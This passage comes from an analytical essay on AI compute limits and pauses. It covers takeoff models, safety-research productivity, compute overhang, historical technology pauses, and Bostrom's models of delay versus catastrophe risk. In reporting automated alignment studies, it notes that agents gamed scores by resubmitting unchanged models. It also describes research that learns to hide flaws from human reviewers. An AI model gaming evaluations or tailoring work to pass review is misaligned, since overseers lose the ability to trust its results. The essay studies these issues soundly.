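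| Research productivity by the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Triples | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

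Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when early knowledge doesn't last and productivity rises, and even then it gains just 3.1 points. When early knowledge lasts, starting immediately is best even if productivity triples, because that knowledge protects against everything that follows.

The best late start is still fairly early, at month 9.2. Progress in the model begins slowly and then speeds up, so by then the lab has covered less than a fifth of the distance to the final system, and about 94 percent of the danger is still ahead. Bostrom's pause begins much later, once the final system exists. A slower takeoff would allow a longer wait. If it lasts 36 months and both conditions hold, the best start is month 26, which lowers the risk by 50 points instead of 44.

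Gan tests only a gradual tripling of productivity, so a burst as large as Bostrom's could change these results. With the model's other numbers unchanged, a pause at month 17 would be worthwhile if each month's research removed more than about a quarter of the remaining danger. Bostrom's burst could plausibly reach that rate for a few months. His advice therefore depends on research speeding up greatly at the end and on developers being able to hold the finished system safely while they study it.

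### How productive is safety research?

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, and the answer could determine which policies are possible. Suppose a government promises to keep the hazard below about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, and to delay development by no more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final system in Gan's model would have a state hazard 57 times the combined ceiling for the three. Reducing it to the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months, even if every chip went to safety research. The 18-month takeoff and the year's delay give the government 30 months. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

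Restrictions can raise the risk of catastrophe when safety research is weak. If the research produces nothing, the compute shares raise that risk by 5 points and the long lag raises it by 17, because both leave people exposed to dangerous models for longer. If it is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, a cap on monthly hazard delays development by 52 months and raises the total risk by 20 points, because a small monthly hazard adds up over several years.

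Recent work by AI agents suggests that some safety research can go very fast. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. After 800 hours of combined work, the agents closed 97 percent of the gap between a model trained that way and one trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic, this cost about $18,000.

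Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the broader task of reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and then tried to improve the score. They weren't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were rejected.

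According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score. Their best methods also improved scores on tests they had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. When 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems, the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could pick the best of roughly 150 attempts while the humans submitted a method without seeing any results. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans.

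In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Within about 60 hours, the early version reached a safety score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is some evidence that each generation of AI can help align the next, though Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

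It's hard to convert these results into a value for m. Suppose the failures that such tests can detect account for a fifth of the danger, and agents fix 85 percent of them. That would be a one-time reduction of 17 percent in the danger, about as much as two months of research would achieve at the rate Gan assumes.

Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to problems without a clear score. They didn't check whether the improvements survive heavy further training on other tasks. Some failures may show up only when an AI works on its own for days, so each experiment would take far longer. They suspect alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, which are easier to measure. The agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance.

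Progress could also look better than it is. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Much alignment research depends on judgements that people make badly, such as what a test on today's model implies about a stronger one. Training automated researchers on human approval teaches them to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, which leaves the ones that reviewers miss.

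Combining the evidence is difficult too. If five safety tests each have a 10 percent chance of passing a dangerous system, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five pass it is one in 100,000. If all five share the same flaw, the chance is still 10 percent. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to share flaws more often than human research, because the AI agents have the same weights and training. In most sciences later results would expose the error, but here people might deploy the dangerous system first. A government that overestimated its safety knowledge this way would end its pause too soon.

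The evidence so far fits Gloor's expectation that AI would speed up the easier parts of research but not the hardest, and it only weakly supports waiting. AI agents probably make safety research more productive as they improve, but on Gan's numbers this matters only if early knowledge also fades. The gains that carried over to models 4.7 times larger are a small sign that early knowledge lasts, although takeoff would involve a much bigger change.

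### A limit imposed years before takeoff

Gan's model begins at the automated coder, so it doesn't cover a limit that starts years earlier, but its formula still gives a rough idea of such a limit's value. Long before takeoff, w is close to zero and all the danger is still ahead, so almost any useful research makes a pause worthwhile on safety grounds. However, researchers then have only weak models to study, and more of what they learn may be out of date by the time it matters.

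Suppose research at that stage is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, and half of the knowledge carries over to takeoff. A year's pause then adds 12 × 0.086 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.13, to the stock of useful knowledge. This lowers the risk from 75 to 70 percent, which is one-seventh of the reduction from the same pause at the start of takeoff.

A limit that began early and stayed in force would do better, because it would also slow takeoff. However, the AI Futures Project expects an early start to add more time before the automated coder arrives than after.

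The early limit could affect safety more by changing the chance of a later pause. The AI Futures Project thinks early pacing would set a precedent and give officials practice. If it raised the chance of a one-year pause at the start of takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, it would reduce risk by another 7 points, more than the safety research itself would. Bostrom fears that people would instead decide an early pause had been pointless and refuse another. If the chance fell from 30 to 10 percent, the early limit would make the early world about 2 points more dangerous overall.

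Nobody choosing a limit today knows when takeoff will begin. A limit adopted now would come at about the right time if takeoff begins in 2027, but years early if it begins in 2031. For someone who thinks these two cases are equally likely within the early world, B is the average of their gains, 35 and 5 points, which is 20. If restricting in a late world loses 5 points, the break-even confidence in a late world falls from 88 to 80 percent.

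## Would limiting compute now cause faster progress later?

The ten-year freeze in the earlier example made the late world more dangerous because it delayed the fast growth in spending until just before TAI. The example assumed that spending would resume growing at its old pace after the freeze. After a real limit, developers might increase spending more slowly than before, or they might use cheaper chips to catch up much faster.

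### The meanings of "overhang"

People use the word "overhang" for several things. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that the writer's friends, when asked to define "hardware overhang", most often said that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. It argues that this concept is useless because the amount of hardware needed depends on the algorithms, and good enough algorithms would need very little.

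A commenter on the post suggested distinguishing two kinds of overhang. Before anyone builds AGI, there is an overhang if developers could find an algorithm that gets them there with less compute than they can already afford. Afterwards, the overhang is how much smarter the first AGI could become by improving its own algorithms without more chips. A commenter on AI Impacts used the term for the gap between the chips needed to train a model and the chips needed to run it. Training GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips, the commenter said, but running it takes about eight, so whoever trains a dangerous model can immediately run many copies of it.

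The overhang that matters for L is the extra room to raise capabilities quickly that the limit creates. Some room would exist anyway, since developers use only a small share of the world's chips for their largest run. A limit does this kind of harm only if it leaves more room when AI becomes dangerous than there would have been without it.

### Does progress resume or catch up?

Zach Stein-Perlman, writing for AI Impacts, compares two simple models of what follows a pause. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays all later progress by two years. In the other, developers almost immediately make up the two years of progress they missed. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

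His four considerations are whether developers can catch up, whether the rule ends suddenly or developers evade it, how AI progress speeds up further AI progress, and how bad it is for progress to come late but fast.

On the first, he asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained in 2018 with the same compute would have been. If it would have been only slightly weaker, compute was the main thing holding developers back, and cheaper chips would let them catch up quickly after a pause. If it would have been much weaker, developers also needed years of practice and work on better algorithms, and they would still need those after a pause.

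Developers probably benefit a good deal from practice. Stein-Perlman expects a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP to go better for a developer who did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. AI progress also leads to more progress, through tools that speed up research and revenue that pays for chips. A pause weakens these feedback loops, which makes full catch-up less likely. But a rule that stopped only capabilities research would weaken them much less than a ban on frontier AI, because companies would still sell their existing models and buy chips to serve their customers.

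### A year's pause, worked through

Gan's takeoff model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a result between the two extremes. In the model, compute doubles every six months, even while the lab pauses. Research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so it doubles every 12 months. A lab's total research by month t is therefore proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1.

Suppose the lab pauses for d months, starting in month z. A later milestone that it would have reached in month t₀ now arrives in month t₁, where

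2^(t₁/12) = 2^(t₀/12) + 2^(z/12) × (2^(d/12) − 1)

The last term represents the research that the lab would have done during the pause and now has to make up. For a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, z is 0 and d is 12, so this term is 1. At full speed the final system arrives in month 18, and 2^(18/12) is 2.83. The sum is 3.83, which gives

t₁ = 12 × log₂(3.83) = 23.2

The lab resumes in month 12 with four times the compute and twice the research speed. It then needs 11.2 months for progress that would have taken 18. Including the first 12 months, the total is 23.2 months, which matches the 5.2-month delay Gan reports for the final system.

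If progress had resumed at its old rate, the final system would have arrived in month 30. With full catch-up, it would have arrived in month 18. The lab therefore makes up 6.8 of the 12 months it lost. If weaker demand slowed chip production so that compute doubled rather than quadrupled during the pause, takeoff would last 14.4 months. If research speed rose in direct proportion to compute, takeoff would last 8.8 months.

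Longer pauses have much larger effects.

| Length of pause | Length of takeoff afterwards | Delay to the final system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 3 months | 16.1 months | 1.1 months |
| 1 year | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |
| 5 years | 1.0 month | 43.0 months |

In the bottom row, compute has grown about a thousandfold. That assumes companies would keep doubling their chips every six months for five years even though they couldn't use them for capabilities research, which is doubtful.

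Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies a similar argument to the international pause in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In that scenario, software progress stops in about 2030, while compute grows 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes takeoff about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, takeoff would be 25 times faster than without the pause. If it collapsed in 2040, takeoff would be about 600 times faster, so one that would have lasted a year could be over in a day. Gan's square-root rule would make these factors 10 and 100, which would still leave people almost no time to respond.

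### Is a faster takeoff more dangerous?

In Gan's model, faster progress after a pause can reduce the risk of catastrophe. Half the danger is state hazard, and a lab that moves faster spends fewer months exposed to it. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a year's pause at the start of takeoff lowers the risk from 75 to 70 percent. The pause itself adds 0.028 to the total hazard, because the first models are weak, but the faster progress afterwards removes 0.201. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the lab then waits with more dangerous models.

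This result depends on the model's assumption that hurrying doesn't make a step more dangerous. Gan acknowledges that catching up could add risk if the hazard rose more than proportionally with speed. That is plausible, since developers in a hurry have less time to test one model before using it to build the next.

If taking a step twice as fast makes it twice as dangerous, the same equations give a risk of 78 percent after the pause, which is higher than without the pause. The risk would be the same with or without the pause if doubling the speed made each step about 1.6 times as dangerous.

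If safety research does work, another drawback of catching up is that less of it gets done before the final system. A lab that resumed at its old pace would have 12 extra months of safety research by then, compared with only 5.2 for a lab that catches up. The next table applies Gan's equations to a year's pause at the start of takeoff, with safety research keeping its usual share of compute.

| Case | Risk if safety research achieves nothing | Risk if it works as Gan assumes |
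|---|---|---|
| No pause | 75% | 75% |
| Compute stands still during the pause | 76% | 40% |
| Compute grows, and speed doesn't affect the danger of a step | 70% | 52% |
| Compute grows, and a step taken twice as fast is twice as dangerous | 78% | 59% |

Overhang therefore removes between a third and just over half of the 35-point gain from the pause. The pause is still well worthwhile if safety research is productive. Otherwise, its value depends on how dangerous it is to hurry.

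People who are optimistic about AI development without restrictions have more reason to fear overhang than pessimists do. Forethought points out that if extinction is already 99 percent likely, making takeoff 100 times faster can't make things much worse. But if the risk is only 10 percent because a shortage of compute would have prevented a fast takeoff, a stockpile of chips could create a danger that hardly existed before.

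### Have other technologies surged after a pause?

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examines 135 entries in a database of technology costs and production, and 21 case studies of technological progress. To count as overhang, a technology had to show a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back towards the trend because its inputs had kept improving during the pause.

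Only land speed records came close to returning to their old trend after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to more important work, and didn't properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. By then engines had improved greatly, and private buyers could get jet engines. Speeds rose extremely fast for two years before stalling again just short of the old trend. Few people had been trying to break the record, since even the most expensive cars built for it cost only tens of millions of dollars. With more money at stake, someone might have put a jet engine in a car sooner, which would have made progress smoother.

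Optical cables fit the expected curve better, but their progress paused for a technical reason, since engineers had to make three design changes work together before they could produce the next generation. The United States' ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933 was clearly an outside interruption. AI Impacts couldn't find comparable cost data for alcohol, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

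Nuclear power offers weak evidence against overhang in AI. Its construction costs fell in the 1960s, then rose sharply as safety rules tightened. Supporters of looser rules hope to cut costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level. Catching up fully with the old trend would make nuclear power about a million times cheaper than it is today, which nobody expects. The evidence is weak because costs probably couldn't have kept falling that fast even without the rules.

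The search as a whole is also less conclusive than the number of cases suggests. A technology can count as evidence against overhang only if something outside it interrupted its progress, and AI Impacts doesn't say how many cases meet this condition. A commenter on AI Impacts added that many technologies are limited by research into the technology itself. AI may instead be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier AI.

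If gw's explanation of the sudden drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss is right, OpenAI may already be an example of progress surging after a pause, though no law imposed that pause.

AI Impacts concludes that overhang is plausible but shouldn't be the default expectation, and that progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. One reason it gives is that AI companies are major buyers of the chips they use, so a pause would slow improvements in them. It also expects investors and talented people to leave a field that governments have restricted. Both effects would be strong under a broad ban that people expected to last, but much weaker under a rule that let companies keep growing by serving customers.

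### How would the limit end?

Even if developers could catch up completely, there would be no surge unless the limit ended. Stein-Perlman lists several ways this could happen abruptly. The limit could expire or meet a condition for ending, the government could repeal it after a foreign breakthrough, or a court could strike it down.

AI Impacts thinks a sudden and complete repeal is unlikely, because governments find rules easier to pass than to remove. The coalition that won a temporary ban will still exist when the ban is due to end, and the restricted industry will probably have less money to oppose that coalition. For example, in 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily halted experiments that combined DNA from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced the ban after a conference the following year, and the rules are still stricter than before the ban.

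AI companies would be harder to hold back if they kept most of their revenue. Forethought notes that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its products. Companies with huge stocks of chips would also have more to gain each year from a repeal of the compute limits.

A growing stockpile also makes an international pause less stable. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country six months behind initially needs 12 months to catch up with a rival that has halted. After two years of growing compute, it needs only 5.7 months, so the rival has less time to notice a secret effort and respond. Both countries must then pay for closer monitoring, which in Gan's example stops being worth the cost after 18.9 months. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could last 31.8 months. A sudden end to the pause can therefore become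 more likely as the damage it would do grows.

### Which limits store up progress?

A training cap with a fixed expiry date is the design most likely to cause a surge. Companies could keep buying chips for their customers, plan their next models, and begin much larger training runs on the day the cap ended.

A cap that rises each year is safer only if it also ends gradually. In the earlier example of a cap that doubles each year, the largest run after three years is an eighth of the size it would otherwise have been. If the law then expires, developers can scale up eightfold at once. If the cap instead rises fourfold a year from then on, training runs never grow faster than they would have without a law. Avoiding the surge therefore means that developers stay permanently 18 months behind where they would have been.

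Rules that divide up a company's compute can also create an overhang. In Gan's version of these rules, capabilities research gets 7.7 percent of compute instead of 50 percent. Ending them suddenly would give researchers 6.5 times as much compute and make progress about 2.5 times as fast. The AI Futures Project worries less about this under domestic rules, because it expects that the United States could slow down by only about a year before China caught up. An international agreement could last much longer and leave far more unused compute.

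Limits on chip production or data centre construction avoid most of the problem because they leave no stockpile to release. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will take four to five years to complete, and significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years. Developers therefore couldn't quickly make up for lost construction after a limit ended.

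If chip supply were limited, leading developers could still take over chips that other companies were using. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A supply limit therefore works best alongside a limit on how much of the supply any one developer can use. *We’re not ready* describes a broader global pause, which would cover the most useful chips and important new algorithms as well as larger models. Governments would lift the pause in steps, each only as large as they could take with negligible catastrophic risk.

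Forethought leans towards stopping the construction of data centres and chip factories first, while letting AI improve slowly through software. If that proved too dangerous, governments could add chips later, but they would find it very hard to destroy chips that companies already depended on. Forethought is unsure about this, because large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones whose reasoning people can't follow, and better software is more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects.

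Plan A would let the chips accumulate but ensure that they could be destroyed. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes kill switches controlled by a rival, and American data centres in Mongolia that China could destroy without bloodshed. Forethought's main doubt is whether the wronged country would retaliate. If the United States broke the agreement, China would have to give up its own data centres to punish it, and the United States might already have copied its best models elsewhere.

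### How large is this part of L?

In a late world, the limit could cause the surge without adding much safety, because it would have held back weaker models years before the dangerous ones existed. Suppose a late world has a 25 percent risk of catastrophe and overhang halves the length of takeoff. Researchers would have half as much time during takeoff, but the lab would also spend half as long with each dangerous model. In Gan's model, the risk rises to 35 percent if speed doesn't affect the danger of a step, and to 51 percent if a step taken twice as fast is twice as dangerous.

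Limiting compute now would cause faster progress later only if the limit is still holding developers back when takeoff comes within reach, and then ends suddenly. Suppose the first condition has a 40 percent chance of being met in a late world. If it is met, a cap with a fixed expiry date might have an 80 percent chance of ending suddenly, compared with 10 percent for one that governments lift gradually. If the faster progress then raises risk by 10 points, overhang contributes 0.4 × 0.8 × 10, or 3.2 points, to L under the fixed cap, and 0.4 points under the gradual one. These probabilities are guesses, but they illustrate how much the way a cap ends could matter.

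Overhang also lowers B. In the earlier example, a limit adopted today gained 35 points if takeoff was about to begin and 5 if it was still years away, for an average of 20. If compute accumulates, the 35-point gain falls to 23, or to 16 if hurried steps are more dangerous. The average then falls to 14 or 10.5. A cap that never let developers exceed their old pace would keep the average at about 20.

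| | B | L from overhang alone | Break-even confidence in a late world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry, speed doesn't affect the danger of a step | 14 | 3.2 | 81% |
| Fixed expiry, hurried steps are more dangerous | 10.5 | 8.3 | 56% |
| Gradual end, speed doesn't affect the danger of a step | 20 | 0.4 | 98% |
| Gradual end, hurried steps are more dangerous | 20 | 1.0 | 95% |

On these numbers, the risk of overhang is a strong reason to oppose a badly designed cap, but not much of a reason to oppose compute limits in general. However, the table leaves out the benefits people lose by waiting for AI, and they lose more under a cap that never lets developers catch up.

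## What is lost if the benefits of AI arrive later?

If a compute limit delays AI, some people will die waiting for a treatment that AI would otherwise have found in time. These deaths add to L if TAI is far off and reduce B if it is near. To include them in the comparison, we have to express them in the same units as the risk of catastrophe.

### When would superintelligence lengthen lives?

Bostrom makes the most detailed case that delay is harmful. His 2026 working paper counts only effects on existing people, and first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing, giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 percent a year,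 which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.

Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent.

The cut-off depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence raised the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the cut-off would be 67 percent.

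### How long is it worth waiting?

A compute limit postpones superintelligence rather than ruling it out, so Bostrom's model of timing is more relevant. Let P be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens now, and r the rate at which safety research reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. His equations imply that waiting is worthwhile as long as

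r × P > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

The left side is how much the risk falls in a year. On the right, m₀ × (1 − P) is the share of people who die during that year but would have survived an immediate launch. The last term is a small correction for the year of ordinary life people get while they wait.

Bostrom sets m₀, the constant yearly death rate, at 2.5 percent, which gives people 40 more years on average. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting the first year is clearly worthwhile, because it lowers the risk by about five percentage points while about 1.25 percent of people miss out on a much longer life. After 9.4 years, the risk has fallen to 19 percent and further waiting is no longer worthwhile.

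The waiting times in this table are Bostrom's, and the second column follows from his formula.

| Share of risk removed each year | Launch once risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
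| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A higher starting risk always justifies a longer wait, but the wait should be longest when safety research moves at a moderate speed. If research is very fast, the risk soon becomes low enough to accept. If it is very slow, many people would die during the wait while the risk hardly fell, so there is little reason to delay the launch, even though the risk is high.

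The model is sensitive to how people value their future years. If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. If people care 3 percent less about each successive year, distant centuries count for little and the best wait rises to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, impatient people want that better life sooner, and launching at once is best. If extra years matter less to people who already expect many, the best wait is 1.1 years.

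The assumed death rate matters even more. Bostrom's model has 2.5 percent of people dying each year, but the real figure is about 0.75 percent, because most people are young or middle-aged. For a short delay, the current death rate is the right one. Putting 0.75 percent into the formula lengthens the wait in the same example from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less if we account for today's population aging. So the model greatly exaggerates the case for hurrying, even for someone who cares only about existing people.

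The best date also varies from person to person. Someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year should accept a launch with a 48 percent risk, if that risk is falling by a tenth a year. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so they gain by waiting for as long as the risk keeps falling. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, and so should a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members. If researchers found a treatment for ageing without superintelligence, it would be reasonable for everyone to wait longer.

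### What does a year's delay cost?

About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. If superintelligence would end all death as soon as it arrived, delaying it by a year would lead to about as many deaths among people alive today, on average, as raising the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.75 percentage points. Lowering that risk by 3 points would then be worth a delay of about four years, and lowering it by 20 points would be worth a delay of more than two decades.

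The real number of lives lost would be smaller. Even excellent medicines take time to test and to reach poor countries, and Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of AGI would quickly reduce death rates. If AI would have prevented a fifth of deaths, a year's delay would lose 0.15 points.

However, delay would cause other losses besides deaths. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year and life after superintelligence would be twice as good as it is now, a safe launch would give them the equivalent of about 65 years of today's life, after discounting. Waiting a year would lose them about 1.4 of those years, or 2.2 percent, which is three times the loss from deaths alone.

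The comparison also assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone, but Bostrom notes that people might survive the launch of a misaligned superintelligence. If an AI takeover would kill only half of all people, a year's delay would lead to as many expected deaths as a 1.5-percentage-point increase in takeover risk. The figure would be lower for people who would hate to live under such an AI.

Much of the loss from delay belongs in B rather than L, because a limit delays TAI most if TAI is near. In the earlier example, a ten-year freeze delayed TAI by 7.7 years in the early world, which would be as bad as adding up to 5.8 points of extinction risk. In the late world, where the freeze didn't delay TAI, people would lose only the benefits of the weaker models that it held back. If those models would have prevented one death in 20, the freeze would lead to 31 million more deaths over ten years.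 That would be a terrible loss, but it equals only about 0.4 points of extinction risk. A cap that kept developers permanently 18 months behind would be as bad as adding up to 1.1 points in either world.

### What if future people count too?

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) examined the same trade-off from an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live. He estimated that our part of the universe contains 10¹³ stars, each of which could support about 10 billion people. Every second of delay in settling them would therefore lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

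Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters far more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor extreme haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so on this view lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, and a one-year delay is justified if it lowers the risk by even a ten-millionth of a point. The same paper recommends emphasizing speed more if one cares mainly about people already alive, so the 2026 paper develops an old argument of Bostrom's rather than reversing his position.

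Delay still has a downside on the impersonal view if humanity might destroy itself in some other way while it waits, such as through a nuclear war that superintelligence could have prevented. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. For example, suppose the chance of a safe launch will rise from 80 to 82 percent over the next year, a proportional improvement of 2.5 percent. If the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent a year, humanity should wait.

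The next table applies this kind of rule to a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year. The 0.1 percent hazard is only an illustration.

| Cost of waiting | Yearly rate | Launch once risk falls to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, at the rate in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Deaths, at today's rate | 0.75% | 6% | 11 years |
| Extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

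The first two rows use the same ethical view and differ only in how many people die each year. Someone who cares only about people alive today might therefore support quite a long delay, provided safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year.

### Growth and services

AI could also make people much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return. In his simple model, using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction. People should keep using it as long as

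yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans today consume about $40,000 each, and a typical estimate of what a year of life is worth to them is $250,000, so the value is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money.

If the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year, people should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption is worth the same amount, this takes 40 years. By then, consumption has risen 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year, people shouldn't start at all, because a year of life is already worth six years of consumption, and 2 percent times 6 is more than the 10 percent that consumption would grow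 each year.

The results also change sharply if the value of extra money falls faster as people get richer. With another standard utility function and a 1 percent risk, people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. Even infinite wealth wouldn't justify a large gamble for them, but longer lives could, because lives saved by medicine can be compared directly with lives lost in a catastrophe. Jones describes the two risk figures as "completely made up", so his model is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for choosing a policy.

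Jones's formula implies that Americans today should accept up to 10/6, or about 1.7, percentage points of extinction risk for a year of such growth. A year's limit on AI compute would therefore be as bad as that much added risk if the growth were lost for good. This overstates the harm if people eventually become just as rich a year later, since their loss is then temporary. The basic model also leaves out any safety gained by waiting. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds this safety gain to Jones's model and, after correcting an error in the code, finds that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

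Customers also lose services when a company moves its chips to safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* estimates this loss for a lab that does only safety research for a period, then follows its normal development path with a delay. In the strictest version, the lab spends a year on safety research and then gives safety all the compute that development doesn't need, so customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose all the value they would have got from AI services over two years, but only 13 percent over five, because most of the value comes later, when models are much better and compute is more plentiful.

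In a less strict version, the lab spends seven and a half months on safety research and then gives customers 39 percent of its compute. Customers lose about half of the two-year value and 4.1 percent of the five-year value. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, this version leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 2 percent for the strict one.

Gan doesn't convert services into risk, but Jones's figures allow a rough conversion. The strict version loses another 8.9 percent of five years of services, or about 0.45 years of consumption if those services were worth as much as everything people consume today. Cutting the risk of death by 6 percentage points for someone with 40 years to live saves 2.4 years of life on average, worth about 14 years of consumption. The strict version therefore looks much better, even with a very generous estimate of what customers lose.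 Companies might still prefer the less strict one, since few could survive 30 months without revenue.

### Is life expectancy the right measure?

Bostrom writes in a footnote that the chance of doom can represent the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Critics object that his test therefore treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone the same as a plan certain to kill 97 percent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find that plan monstrous. The gamble is arguably worse, because the plan would be certain to leave survivors who could have children and rebuild.

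Part of this objection has a fair answer. The 97 percent figure is only the risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy, and Bostrom states that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. Deliberately killing people may also be wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology is not, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. But the objection also applies to his more careful models, in some of which launching is the best choice at risks of 19 or even 69 percent. So a gain in average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch, though people would still die because of the delay.

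The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is angrier about the omission of future people. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that Bostrom can't escape responsibility by leaving the impersonal analysis for later, because policymakers may act on the half he published. He adds that the paper ignores most of what living people want, since many of them care about what happens to humanity after they die and wouldn't accept a substantial risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life. Häggström thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

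Bostrom's preface warns that the paper leaves out important factors, including the impersonal view. Working out what one ethical view implies before combining it with others also has some value. Governments usually spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in a thousand years, so a model of existing people's interests is relevant to what governments will do. However, someone can care more about the living without being indifferent to human extinction. For anyone who cares even moderately about humanity's survival, Bostrom's cut-offs are too high.

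Other critics doubt the size of the benefit. The 1,400-year figure depends on superintelligence curing ageing for everyone, including people who couldn't pay. The calculation also treats death as the worst outcome, though a few people who controlled a superintelligence might instead oppress everyone else for a very long time. Allowing for that would lower the acceptable risk. But Bostrom also deliberately leaves out more radical possibilities, such as copying human minds into computers, that could make lives longer still. These disputes have a limited effect on the 97 percent figure, since even a life expectancy of 400 years would give a cut-off of 90 percent. They matter more for the harm from a short delay, which depends on how many deaths AI would prevent in its first few years.

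### How values change the break-even confidence

The cap with a gradual end had a B of 20 points and an L of 0.4, before counting any delayed benefits. If it also delays TAI by a year in both early and late worlds, we subtract the loss from that delay from B and add it to L. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for someone who thinks catastrophe is much less likely and puts B at 3 points.

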